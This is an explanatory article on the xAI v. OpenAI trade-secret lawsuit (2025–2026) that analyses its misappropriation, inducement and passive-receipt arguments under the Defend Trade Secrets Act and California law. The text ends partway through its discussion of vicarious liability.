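# xAI v. OpenAI (2026) and trade-secret suits over hiring between AI companies

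## The case and the law behind it

*X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc.* was a trade-secret lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of recruiting xAI employees to get xAI's confidential code and plans. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok chatbot and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Musk co-founded it and has since sued it several times. xAI filed this suit in federal court in San Francisco in September 2025, after a series of employees had left, most of them for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good on 15 June 2026.

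A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code can qualify, and so can a list of what a company pays its suppliers. People who move between rivals remember some of this information, and a few take it with them on a laptop. The deciding question in the suit was what a company that recruits a rival's employee must itself have done before a court will hold it liable, which is narrower than whether anyone took anything from xAI.

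### The departures of summer 2025

Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession that summer, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Other reports describe all eight as leaving for OpenAI, which is slightly inaccurate because one never started there.

xAI accused Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, of uploading its entire source code base to a personal cloud account while OpenAI was recruiting him, and of disclosing confidential information in an interview presentation to OpenAI on 13 July 2025. It also cited a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, about a link that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li. xAI believed the link led to a cloud storage location, and said Li uploaded the code the following day. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI replied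 that the link opened a folder of hiring paperwork, that xAI itself had said the code went to Li's own account, and that the presentation never took place.

According to its answer to the complaint, OpenAI offered Li a job on 28 July, he had accepted by 1 August, and OpenAI later revoked the offer. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator, summarised the answer in a post gathered with Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI is suing him separately.

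Jimmy Fraiture, the other engineer at the centre of the complaint, did join OpenAI. xAI said that after accepting OpenAI's offer he used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer, to copy source code from his work laptop to a personal device. By xAI's account, he copied the code on 31 July and deleted it while on garden leave, when a departing employee stays on the payroll but does no work. OpenAI argued that he therefore no longer had the code when he started there on 2 September and could not have used it in his new job. Brittain (2025), in *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*, noted that xAI did not sue Fraiture in this case.

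The third figure was a senior finance executive whom the complaint did not name. xAI accused him of taking to OpenAI its "secret sauce" for building data centers quickly. OpenAI replied that he had used that phrase to describe xAI's data center team, and that a team of people is not a trade secret. It added that xAI's first complaint did not accuse him of downloading or passing on anything. xAI's evidence of bad intent was that he had refused to sign a termination certificate, which confirms that a departing employee has returned or deleted company material, and had used profanity in the email refusing it.

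xAI had less against the other former employees. Two admitted that they had kept xAI work chats on personal devices and later shared the information with a third party whom xAI did not identify. Another tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI, and two more had simply changed jobs.

### Nine months in court

- 24 September 2025: xAI sues OpenAI, a month after suing Li. Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's law firm, gives the date.
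- 2 October: OpenAI files its answer and a motion to dismiss.
- Mid-October: xAI replaces its complaint with a longer one. On 28 October Lin confirms that the new complaint makes OpenAI's motion moot, so OpenAI has to file another.
- 24 February 2026: Lin dismisses the first amended complaint with leave to amend, and gives xAI until 17 March.
- 9 March: Lin refuses xAI a six-month pause to look for more facts. xAI should have investigated before it sued, she wrote, in the order that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes.
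- March: xAI files its second amended complaint, which concentrates on Li's presentation.
- 15 June: Lin dismisses that complaint with prejudice. Continuing would be "futile", in the word that Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes from her order.

In February, Lin gave xAI leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint. xAI could fix the faults she had identified, but could not add claims or defendants without asking her first. Dismissal with prejudice means xAI can no longer amend its complaint or bring the same claim against OpenAI again, though it can appeal the ruling.

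The first complaint also contained two claims under California law. One was intentional interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongly disrupting business relationships from which the plaintiff expected to profit. The other was under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another law as unfair competition. OpenAI argued that California's trade secrets act is the only civil remedy in state law for conduct of this kind, so it displaces both claims. OpenAI also argued that the act displaces other state claims based on the same facts even when the plaintiff has not sued under it.

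xAI seems to have dropped the interference claim when it rewrote the complaint in October. Mealey’s, in *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026), lists only the federal claim and the unfair competition claim as the ones Lin threw out in February. Whether Lin accepted the displacement argument hardly matters to the outcome. In the original complaint, the only unlawful act behind the unfair competition claim was the alleged violation of the federal trade secrets statute, and a claim built that way falls with the federal one. Reports of the June ruling mention only trade secrets, and that ruling closed the case.

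### What the federal statute requires

The federal claim rested on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court over its misappropriation if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. A chatbot sold across the country easily meets that condition. The plaintiff must then show that the information is a trade secret and that *this defendant* misappropriated it.

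The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) includes nearly any kind of business, scientific or technical information as a possible trade secret, and explicitly includes code. To qualify, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value of its own because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

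xAI put a good deal of work into this part. By the account that Tishler gave at Beck Reed Riden, the October complaint ran to 34 pages and claimed as secrets:

- Grok's source code, architecture and training methods
- the design of the computing clusters that run the model
- techniques for cabling, powering and cooling data centers
- product roadmaps and supplier prices

To show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, xAI attached its confidentiality agreements and described how it restricted access to the code and watched for unusual downloads. These measures did not decide the case, because xAI lost on the other half of the claim, misappropriation.

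Misappropriation takes two main forms. In the first, a person acquires a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. In the second, a person discloses or uses a secret without the owner's consent, and one of the following also holds:

- the person used improper means to learn it
- the person knew or had reason to know, at the time, that it came through someone who had used improper means
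- the person knew or had reason to know, at the time, that it came with a duty of secrecy, or through someone who owed the owner such a duty

A further branch deals with secrets learned by accident and has no bearing here.

"Improper means" covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty to maintain secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. Congress expressly excluded reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a rival that works out the same technique by itself has not used improper means.

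An engineer who copies his employer's code to a private account a week before he leaves, in breach of a confidentiality agreement, may already have misappropriated it. Acquiring the code by improper means is enough, even if he never opens the files again. His next employer has not yet done anything that the definition covers. It becomes liable if it takes in the code with reason to know where the code came from, or uses it with that knowledge.

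OpenAI relied on the knowledge requirement in its October motion. It pointed out that xAI had not said what Li's presentation contained or who at OpenAI saw it, and argued that without those details nobody could infer that OpenAI's staff had reason to recognise a stolen secret.

Under vicarious liability, a company can also be liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if its management did nothing wrong. But Li never became an OpenAI employee, and the copying that xAI described in Fraiture's case happened before he started work at OpenAI.

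The statute lists inducement as one of the improper means of getting a secret, not as a third form of misappropriation alongside acquisition and disclosure or use. Read literally, the definition might not cover a company that urged an engineer to steal code but never received, disclosed or used any of it. Lin did not need to settle that question, because she held both times that xAI's facts did not support an inference that OpenAI had encouraged theft at all.

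### How a court tests a complaint

Lin ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no valid claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and hears no witnesses, so Lin did not decide whether anyone stole trade secrets. A plaintiff normally has to survive this motion to benefit from discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and testimony.

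Two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), require a complaint to state a plausible claim. It must contain facts from which a court can reasonably infer liability, and facts that show only a possibility of misconduct are not enough. Judges give no weight to sentences that only repeat the words of the statute. They also discount facts that fit the plaintiff's theory but fit an innocent explanation better.

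Both rules hurt xAI. In its first complaint, xAI alleged "on information and belief" that OpenAI had acquired xAI's secrets through improper means. Lawyers use that phrase for things a client suspects but cannot know first-hand. Courts allow it but still expect supporting facts, and xAI's sentence nearly copied the statutory definition. The recruiter's link, by contrast, was a fact, and its timing looks suspicious. But recruiters routinely send candidates links to paperwork, and xAI did not claim that Li had put any code there.

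Some plaintiffs meet this standard. In July 2025 Lin, the judge in xAI's case, let the logistics company Flexport proceed with a trade secret claim against Freightmate AI, a competitor that a former Flexport employee had joined. She accepted an inference that Freightmate had used the secrets. According to OpenAI's description of the case, Flexport alleged that the employee had kept the files and that Freightmate had then launched, at "incredible" speed, a product with functions similar to those of the stolen code. OpenAI cited the case to show what xAI's complaint lacked, so it had a reason to emphasize the differences.

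News coverage has often blurred the difference between alleging and proving. A February Ars Technica headline, which Tishler's firm, Beck Reed Riden, reproduced in *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said Musk "has no proof". The Reuters report of the June ruling said xAI "failed to show" that OpenAI had induced Li to talk. But xAI did not yet have to prove its claims, only to allege enough to support them. It failed to meet that lower standard, so in that sense the defeat is worse than the headlines suggest.

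It also means that no court has tested OpenAI's denials. OpenAI told Lin in October that discovery would show Li's presentation never happened. There was no discovery on the point, and xAI lost in June even though Lin had to assume that the presentation did happen.

### Noncompetes and inevitable disclosure

In many places, employers can protect their secrets by asking staff to sign a noncompete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. California voids nearly all of these agreements under the California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024). Since January 2024, its text has required courts to apply it to any noncompete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored", outside a few exceptions. Under the California Code's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, such a contract is unenforceable wherever the parties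 signed it, and an employer who tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. Confidentiality agreements remain lawful, so xAI could require its engineers to keep its secrets, but it could not use a contract to stop them from joining OpenAI.

Some courts outside California accept the theory of inevitable disclosure. On this theory, a person who moves to a similar job at a competitor is bound to use the old employer's secrets, so a court may step in before that happens. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, decided by a federal appeals court under Illinois law in 1995. William Redmond, a general sales manager at Pepsi, was leaving for a similar post at Quaker Oats, the maker of Gatorade. Pepsi argued that he could not help relying on what he knew of its pricing and marketing plans, though it did not accuse him of stealing anything. The court upheld an order keeping him out of the new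 job for six months.

A California appeals court rejected the theory of inevitable disclosure in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. Doug Whyte sold locks to The Home Depot for Schlage, then left to do much the same work for its rival Kwikset. The Home Depot accounted for 38 percent of Schlage's sales. Whyte had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court reasoned that barring him from the job because of what he knew would impose, after the fact, a noncompete that he had never agreed to and that California would not have enforced even if he had.

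Although California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, they can still issue orders against *threatened* misappropriation. FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief*, by the employers' lawyer Tyler Paetkau, argues that the same evidence could often support either theory. A near-identical job and a lack of candour about leaving would count under both. Paetkau has a point about orders restraining an individual, but his argument is less useful to a company seeking damages from the new employer for something already done.

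*Whyte* is a state court's reading of state law, and xAI sued under a federal statute, so the decision did not bind Lin. The DTSA expressly brings in state policy only in its rules on injunctions, which do not determine who is liable. A federal court may restrain threatened misappropriation, but its order may not prevent someone from taking a job. Any conditions it sets on the job must rest on evidence of a threat and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on trade.

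On liability, the federal definition leads to much the same result as California law. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, so a prediction that a new hire will someday use one does not qualify. Federal judges in California have also applied the state's position to DTSA claims. OpenAI cited several such rulings, including *Valeo v. Nvidia* from August 2025, in which the court refused to presume disclosure even though the employee had taken a document from the previous employer. OpenAI had reason to select favourable cases, but Tishler, who represented neither side, also wrote that federal courts in the region consistently require specific allegations of use.

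xAI never called its theory inevitable disclosure. OpenAI supplied the label, and it suits some of the eight better than others. For the finance executive and the people who had merely changed jobs, the first complaint had little to offer beyond what they knew and where they went. Li and Fraiture are different, because xAI accused both of taking files. A court that accepted inevitable disclosure might have been quicker to restrain the two engineers, but xAI would still have needed facts connecting those files to something OpenAI did.

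## Did OpenAI encourage the theft?

xAI tried to connect the copied files to OpenAI mainly through inducement, the claim that OpenAI had encouraged or directed its engineers to take secrets or give them away. Inducement concerns what the hiring company did before anyone changed jobs. That suited xAI, because Li never joined OpenAI and Fraiture copied his files while still on xAI's payroll. xAI made the argument in two versions. In the complaint that Lin dismissed in February, OpenAI had encouraged engineers to copy code. In the one she dismissed in June, it had encouraged one engineer to talk.

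### The recruiter and the copied code

In its original complaint, xAI accused OpenAI of having "directed, instructed, financially rewarded, and/or otherwise encouraged" theft by Li, Fraiture and the finance executive. OpenAI quoted the phrase in its October motion as an example of an unsupported accusation. The "and/or" meant that xAI was not committing itself to any one of the four. xAI also described a "hiring spree" meant to obtain its confidential information, and said OpenAI had used large pay packages to entice the two engineers to steal code, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025).

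The facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the theft were weaker. Several people had left xAI at about the same time. Two of them, Li and Fraiture, had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, and both had copied source code in the weeks they were arranging to move.

The timeline for Li helped xAI most. He allegedly gave OpenAI a presentation on 13 July 2025, and xAI said OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with it and "strung Li along" afterwards. On 24 July the recruiter sent the Signal message about the link. Li allegedly uploaded the code on 25 July, and OpenAI offered him a job on 28 July. This sequence looks like a trade of the code for a job.

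OpenAI said the link opened a folder of hiring paperwork, and OpenAI (2025) reproduced the recruiter's emails in its answer to the complaint to support this. A few days later the recruiter sent an updated link with the offer. OpenAI also said that Li could not upload files to the folder or download them from it, and that xAI had access to his email and knew all this. The account at least fits the dates, because a candidate who is about to get an offer on the 28th might well receive the benefits paperwork on the 24th.

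The idea of a trade fits the other two less well. Fraiture had already accepted OpenAI's offer when he copied code on 31 July, so he did not need the code to get the job. xAI said the finance executive had quit as part of a "corrupt bargain" with OpenAI. OpenAI said he had no contact with it until several weeks after he left xAI. If that is true, he could not have made a bargain with OpenAI before he quit.

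Before she ruled, Lin told xAI what was missing from its case. On 30 January 2026, she sent both sides her tentative view that she would grant OpenAI's motion "in full", as Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reported. At the hearing the following week, xAI's lawyers argued that they could not have evidence of OpenAI urging anyone to steal until discovery, and that their theory was plausible enough for the case to reach that stage.

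In her February order, the judge held that xAI's allegations did not support an inference that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes the order at length. She accepted that several employees had taken confidential information before leaving for OpenAI, and that two of them had been messaging the same recruiter on an encrypted app at around that time, but found these facts insufficient "without more". Li and Fraiture had moved code to their own devices, but she saw "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so".

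Her conclusion makes sense because the summer could have looked much the same if OpenAI had encouraged nothing. Recruiters talk to people who are thinking of leaving, and two engineers heading for the same company could easily deal with the same recruiter. An engineer who wants to keep his employer's code has to copy it before he loses access, so the copying would happen close to the job negotiations whether or not anyone had asked him to do it.

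OpenAI says xAI had its own staff use personal messaging apps for work, which makes a recruiter's use of Signal less remarkable, though it is the detail that sounds worst. xAI did know about one of the messages to Li, the one about the link.

The engineers' pay is also weak evidence that OpenAI encouraged the theft. xAI itself had offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars in cash and stock. OpenAI argued that salary could be evidence of a bribe only if xAI claimed that the engineers were being paid more than they would be worth without stolen secrets, which xAI had not done.

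Earlier decisions from the same federal district supported the same conclusion. In *Arthur J. Gallagher v. Tarantino* (2020), a company said that a competitor had directed departing staff to take its secrets. The court found no specific facts to support that claim. It reasoned that the employees could have taken the material without the competitor's knowledge, even if the competitor later benefited, and that pay incentives that made ordinary business sense did not change this. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), an employee had allegedly met the rival's chief executive repeatedly before resigning and downloaded thousands of files. The court still would not infer that the employee was acting as the rival's agent. Both cases come from OpenAI's brief, so they are the ones most favorable to it. Even so, xAI's facts about OpenAI were no stronger than those that failed in *Alert Enterprise*,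 since xAI could not identify any meeting at which anyone supposedly planned the theft.

### The interview presentation

In its March complaint, xAI made Li's presentation central and alleged a motive for OpenAI. Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot model, was released in July 2025, the month of the alleged presentation. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, xAI said OpenAI knew that its forthcoming ChatGPT update "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. xAI also said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, and that Li understood both.

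Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model, after it has learned from a huge amount of text, to make it more capable and better behaved. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This is particularly useful for teaching it to reason through hard problems. The general techniques are public, but a company's specific choices, such as which tasks it uses and how it scores the answers, can be trade secrets.

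The new version fixed the fault Lin had found in February, at least on its face, because it alleged that OpenAI had acted by asking Li about his work. If Li answered with secrets, OpenAI would also have received them, so the same exchange would include both the encouragement and the disclosure.

However, the presentation came twelve days before Li allegedly uploaded the source code, so xAI's best evidence that someone took its material had little to do with its best evidence that OpenAI asked for any.

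In its motion to dismiss the amended claim, OpenAI said the new material focused on Li and the finance executive "and not on OpenAI's conduct", according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had cited the first slide of a presentation Li created, heise online's *AI secrets* reports, but a slide deck is better evidence of what Li was prepared to say than of what OpenAI wanted to hear. In April, OpenAI called the allegations about the presentation speculative (MLex, 2026).

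Lin dismissed the second version because she saw nothing unusual in the request. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), she wrote that xAI was treating a question about a candidate's earlier work as encouragement to reveal secrets learned there. She called such questions "a routine part of the hiring process". She took the same view of OpenAI's efforts to work out where Li would fit best, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

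A candidate can answer the question honestly without revealing confidential information. An engineer might say that he worked on post-training for a reasoning model, led a team of five and spent most of the year on mathematics problems. A good interviewer would learn a lot from that. The engineer would breach his duty of confidentiality only if he chose to explain the parts his employer keeps secret. So the question alone does not show that the interviewer wanted confidential information.

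Lin also worried that the opposite rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". That would be a serious problem in AI, where nearly every experienced candidate comes from a competitor. It could also affect xAI, which presumably asked its own founders about their past work. OpenAI had pointed out in its answer that those founders included people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

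OpenAI also said that it tells employees it does not want other companies' confidential information, and that it requires all incoming staff to agree not to bring any. This is some evidence against a policy of soliciting secrets. It is weaker evidence in Li's case, because the agreement OpenAI described is for people who are joining, and he was still a candidate in mid-July.

Lin separately found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. That finding bears more on whether OpenAI acquired trade secrets than on whether it encouraged the theft.

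The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* attributes to Lin the view that xAI had tried to recast ordinary Silicon Valley hiring as a conspiracy. The article credits "the courthouse record" but doesn't put the words in quotation marks. Reuters, Bloomberg Law and MLex all quoted from the order in June, but the phrase doesn't appear in their reports or in The Next Web's own report from the day of the ruling, *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). It is best read as a journalist's paraphrase, which is fair in spirit, but Lin is not known to have written it. The later article also describes Li as newly hired, which he never was.

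### Timing, motive and questions together

The allegations in xAI's two complaints make a better argument together than either complaint did alone. A company that wants a rival's secrets is unlikely to ask for them in writing, and this recruiter was using an encrypted app. xAI says OpenAI was behind on certain techniques, found an engineer who knew them, had him present his work in the month Grok 4 came out, and kept talking to him until he copied the code. Six days later, a second engineer in touch with the same recruiter also copied code. Any one of these events could be innocent, but they are harder to dismiss together.

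Under the *Twombly* standard, which OpenAI quoted, xAI needed only facts that "raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence". A motive, a targeted interview and two thefts within a week were arguably enough to justify letting xAI see the recruiter's messages.

But combining facts strengthens the case only if each fact is more likely when the hiring company is encouraging theft than when it is simply hiring. Motive doesn't meet this condition, because a company that has fallen behind in reinforcement learning has good reason to recruit people who are good at it and ask them about it in interviews. By showing more convincingly that OpenAI needed Li's expertise, xAI also gave a better explanation of why OpenAI would want to hire him without any theft.

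The timing is weak evidence too, because people copy files before they leave. The second engineer is the hardest part to explain without encouragement from OpenAI, but besides sharing a recruiter, both men were leaving xAI for the same competitor in the same few weeks. Lin did weigh the February facts together, since she listed the cluster of departures, the shared recruiter and the encrypted messages in a single sentence before finding them insufficient.

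Her answer on discovery is easier to criticise. If OpenAI did encourage anyone, the proof would probably be on the phones of the recruiter and the engineers, and requiring that proof before discovery protects careful wrongdoers as well as innocent employers. Still, xAI was better able to investigate than most plaintiffs. According to OpenAI, xAI could read Li's email, and it had already sued him separately. OpenAI also said that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI before the suit what information was allegedly missing, so that they could check whether any of it had reached OpenAI, and that xAI never replied. If so, xAI seems to have had other ways to investigate.

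Lin's June reasoning seems right on the reported facts, but her warning about employers is broader than necessary. A court could hold a company liable when its interviewers press a candidate for details of a method they know is confidential, without exposing employers to liability for only asking what a candidate has worked on.

xAI does not appear to have described any such pressing. The published parts of the order mention questions about Li's previous work and his fit for a role, and nothing more pointed. Lin's own wording is also narrower than her warning. She wrote that "merely" asking about previous work was not enough "without more", which leaves room for a case where a plaintiff can show what the interviewers actually asked. Apple has since made allegations of its own about OpenAI's interviews.

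### What would have been enough

After the February ruling, Tishler set out at Beck Reed Riden the kinds of facts that could connect OpenAI to the taking of secrets. Two of them concern encouragement:

- a recruiter explicitly telling an engineer to bring confidential material
- a job that depended on handing over trade secrets

OpenAI's arguments suggest two more kinds of evidence: pay that makes sense only if part of it was for the secrets, and a recruiting link set up to receive files, especially if an engineer then uploaded code to it. OpenAI did not concede that either would be enough, and it had an interest in making the list sound demanding. But neither is a confession, so xAI could have alleged inducement from indirect evidence if that evidence was hard to explain as ordinary recruiting.

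An explicit instruction would have been the best evidence of encouragement, but it is also the least likely to turn up. Tishler wrote in February that the central question was whether xAI could make allegations of this kind from public information, without discovery. Lin gave xAI three weeks to rewrite its complaint and then refused its request for a longer pause. The rewritten complaint added the allegations about the motive and the presentation.

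xAI came closest to a conditional job offer with Li, in its account of an unsatisfied OpenAI that kept him waiting until he had the code. Yet it never alleged that OpenAI had made the job depend on the secrets, as Tishler noted. It had an upload on 25 July and an offer on 28 July. For the second to be a reward for the first, somebody at OpenAI had to know about the upload, and OpenAI says Li never told it.

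## What counts as a company acquiring or using a secret

A company can be liable for a stolen secret even if it never asked anyone to steal it. It is liable if it knowingly acquires or uses the secret, or if an employee uses it on the job. xAI's claims failed on each of these grounds. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reported that in February Lin found no "nonconclusory allegations that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed, or used xAI's trade secrets". An allegation is conclusory when it asserts the legal result without supporting facts. By June, xAI's case for acquisition rested only on what happened in Li's interview.

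### What OpenAI's staff knew

Anything OpenAI learned would have come from Li rather than from xAI itself, so much depended on what OpenAI knew or had reason to know. In its October motion, OpenAI cited *Navigation Holdings v. Molavi*, a 2020 decision from the same federal district, which requires that the defendant knew or had reason to know both that the information was secret and that the person who passed it on acted wrongfully. "Reason to know" helps plaintiffs because they can rely on what a sensible person would have concluded from the circumstances, without proving what anyone was actually thinking.

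xAI's main evidence of knowledge was a slide deck that Li had made. The first slide carried the words "confidential material", heise online reports, and an xAI employee said that later slides contained trade secrets. But xAI did not allege that Li had used the slides when he applied to OpenAI. It wanted Lin to infer that, and then to infer more. Tishler set out the chain in July, in a post gathered with Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*:

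- Li showed the slide marked "confidential" or read it aloud.
- OpenAI's engineers took the word to mean xAI's confidential information, and not Li's own nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI about the recruitment process.
- They also understood that the material was a trade secret, and not merely sensitive.

Every step had a possible innocent explanation. Under *In re Century Aluminum* (2013), a ruling of the federal appeals court above Lin's, if a plaintiff's story is no more plausible than an innocent explanation, the plaintiff must add facts that tend to exclude the innocent one. Tishler found that xAI had added no such facts.

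The middle inference is stronger than this suggests. An engineer who watches a candidate from a rival put up a slide marked confidential would most naturally assume that the information is the rival's. Specialists in reinforcement learning who heard unpublished details of how xAI had trained Grok 4 might also have had reason to know that the details were confidential. xAI's trouble was with the first step, showing that anyone at OpenAI saw the slide. If nobody did, its label is no evidence of what they knew.

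xAI also had a Signal message, which was the nearest it came to showing that OpenAI knew about the copied code. Four hours after Li downloaded the code, the recruiter wrote "nw!" to him. xAI read this as "no way!", the reaction of someone excited to be getting the code. OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin mentioned the dispute in a footnote, and by Belanger's account xAI's own reading would not have been enough to show that the recruiter or OpenAI had opened the files or asked for them. That seems right. A recruiter who learns that a candidate has copied his employer's code does not thereby have the code.

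### Why receiving a secret was not enough

Lin had another reason for rejecting the claim in June, which could matter more to other companies. She held that acquisition requires something active, and that even if Li did disclose secrets, xAI had described at most "passive receipt of trade secrets". Tishler, who quotes those words at Beck Reed Riden, compares the reasoning to that in *Silvaco v. Intel*, a California case about circuit-design software.

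Silvaco sold SmartSpice, a program that simulates electronic circuits. It accused a competitor, Circuit Semantics, of building stolen Silvaco secrets into a rival program with the help of two former Silvaco employees, and won a judgment. Silvaco then sued Circuit Semantics's customers, including Intel. Intel had only the executable version of the rival program, the strings of numbers that a computer runs, and never had the source code that programmers write and read. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp*, Rushing (2010) wrote for the appeals court that Intel therefore had not acquired, disclosed or used any secret.

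In reaching that result, Rushing looked up "acquire" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. In its broadest sense, it means to receive something or come into possession of it. But Rushing thought the word "implies more than passive reception" and suggests conduct aimed at getting the thing. Someone who passively receives a secret, and neither discloses nor uses it, would not be guilty of misappropriation.

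*Silvaco* gives the June ruling weaker support than it first appears. Intel never possessed the source code in any sense, and Rushing wrote that the court did not need to decide the outer limits of acquisition. The remarks about passive receipt were unnecessary to the result, so later courts can use them as guidance but need not follow them. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, slightly overstates *Silvaco* by citing it as holding that possession without use is not misappropriation, since Rushing accepted that wrongful acquisition can be misappropriation even without use.

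Later courts have mostly agreed. In *Business Solutions v. Ganatra* (2020), a federal court in California's Central District wrote that a person acquires a secret by actively seeking ownership or control of it, not by being "merely a passive recipient".

*As A Reminder That California Has Rejected The Doctrine Of Inevitable Disclosure*, by Mann-O'Halloran and Miller, describes a similar ruling by a state appeals court in *Hooked Media v. Apple*, also from 2020. Apple had hired three people from Hooked, a start-up, after talks about buying the company ended. Within weeks, one of them produced a plan for a recommendation system much like Hooked's, and an expert found the two companies' source code similar. Apple still won without a trial. The court reasoned that possessing a secret does not show that a company acquired it improperly, and that engineers may draw on the knowledge and skills they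 gained in an earlier job.

An older case is more encouraging for plaintiffs. Proskauer's *San Jose Constr., Inc. v. S.B.C.C., Inc* (2007) describes how the assistant of a man named Foust copied documents and data from San Jose Construction. The material ended up on the computers of another company, South Bay, and in its project binders. At South Bay's direction, Foust returned some documents and erased some data. The trial court ruled for South Bay, but the appeals court reversed because a jury could find that South Bay had acquired or used the secrets through Foust. The case is very different from one in which a company only hears a candidate talk, because South Bay had a competitor's documents in its project binders.

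These are mostly state-law cases, and xAI sued under the DTSA. But California's act, which ALFA International, a network of law firms, reproduces, has almost the same wording on knowing acquisition as the federal statute, so a federal judge has good reason to consult *Silvaco*. Neither text distinguishes active from passive acquisition, and there are two sensible ways to read them:

- The knowledge requirement already protects innocent recipients. A further requirement of active conduct would then mainly protect recipients who know what they are getting.
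- Congress wrote "acquisition" when it could have written "receipt". The criminal provision in the same chapter of federal law does cover people who receive or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen.

The distinction is fairly secure when a company does not know what it has received, because Rushing's main reason was that nobody ordinarily acquires something inadvertently. It is open to argument when the company does know, since a company that recognises a rival's secret and goes on listening is not acting inadvertently.

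Lin seems to have extended the rule to that company too. According to heise online, OpenAI would have done nothing actionable even if it knew that Li had obtained the secrets unlawfully and was passing them on, unless it then actively acquired, used or disclosed them. This is a journalist's paraphrase, and the order may be narrower. If the paraphrase is accurate, interviewers can knowingly listen to a rival's secrets as long as they do not seek them and their company does not use them.

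Passive recipients clearly need some protection. Belanger reports that Li had connected the private cloud account holding xAI's code to ChatGPT. It would be odd if OpenAI legally acquired every secret that a customer linked to its product. An interview is a harder case because the company arranges it and sends its engineers to learn something. Even then, xAI would have had a claim if it could show that OpenAI knowingly used what Li told it, so the rule hurts plaintiffs most when use is hard to detect.

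### Did xAI allege that OpenAI used anything?

A company uses a secret when it exploits it for its own advantage, for example by building it into a product. Running a finished product that somebody else made with the secret is not use. Rushing compared Intel to a person eating a pie, who does not use the recipe even if the baker stole it.

Tishler has given two accounts of whether xAI's first amended complaint accused OpenAI of using the secrets. In October 2025, she wrote at Beck Reed Riden that the complaint accused OpenAI of incorporating xAI's methods into its systems for training models, which allegedly made them more efficient. In March 2026, she wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received any of the secrets or incorporated them into its systems.

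The most likely explanation is that xAI asserted use but gave no facts to support it. A judge disregards an assertion like that, so a lawyer summarising the ruling might reasonably write that xAI had not alleged use at all. Lin's word "nonconclusory" fits this explanation, because she would not have needed it if xAI had not alleged use.

The October post may also be unreliable in places. Tishler wrote there that xAI alleged Li had opened his private accounts from OpenAI's network, and that OpenAI learned of this during his onboarding. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Li never worked at OpenAI. Even by that post's account, xAI did not identify a product or a piece of OpenAI's code that showed the use.

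### Liability for what employees did

Under vicarious liability, xAI would not have had to show what OpenAI's managers knew, but the theory covers only wrongs that employees commit on the job. According to the Daily Journal, Lin rejected it in February because the former xAI employees did not yet work at OpenAI when they allegedly took the material, and xAI had no facts to show that they used it after they joined.

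She went through the employees one by one. Li's case was the simplest. He never started at OpenAI, partly because of a court order xAI had won, so he could not have used anything as an OpenAI employee.

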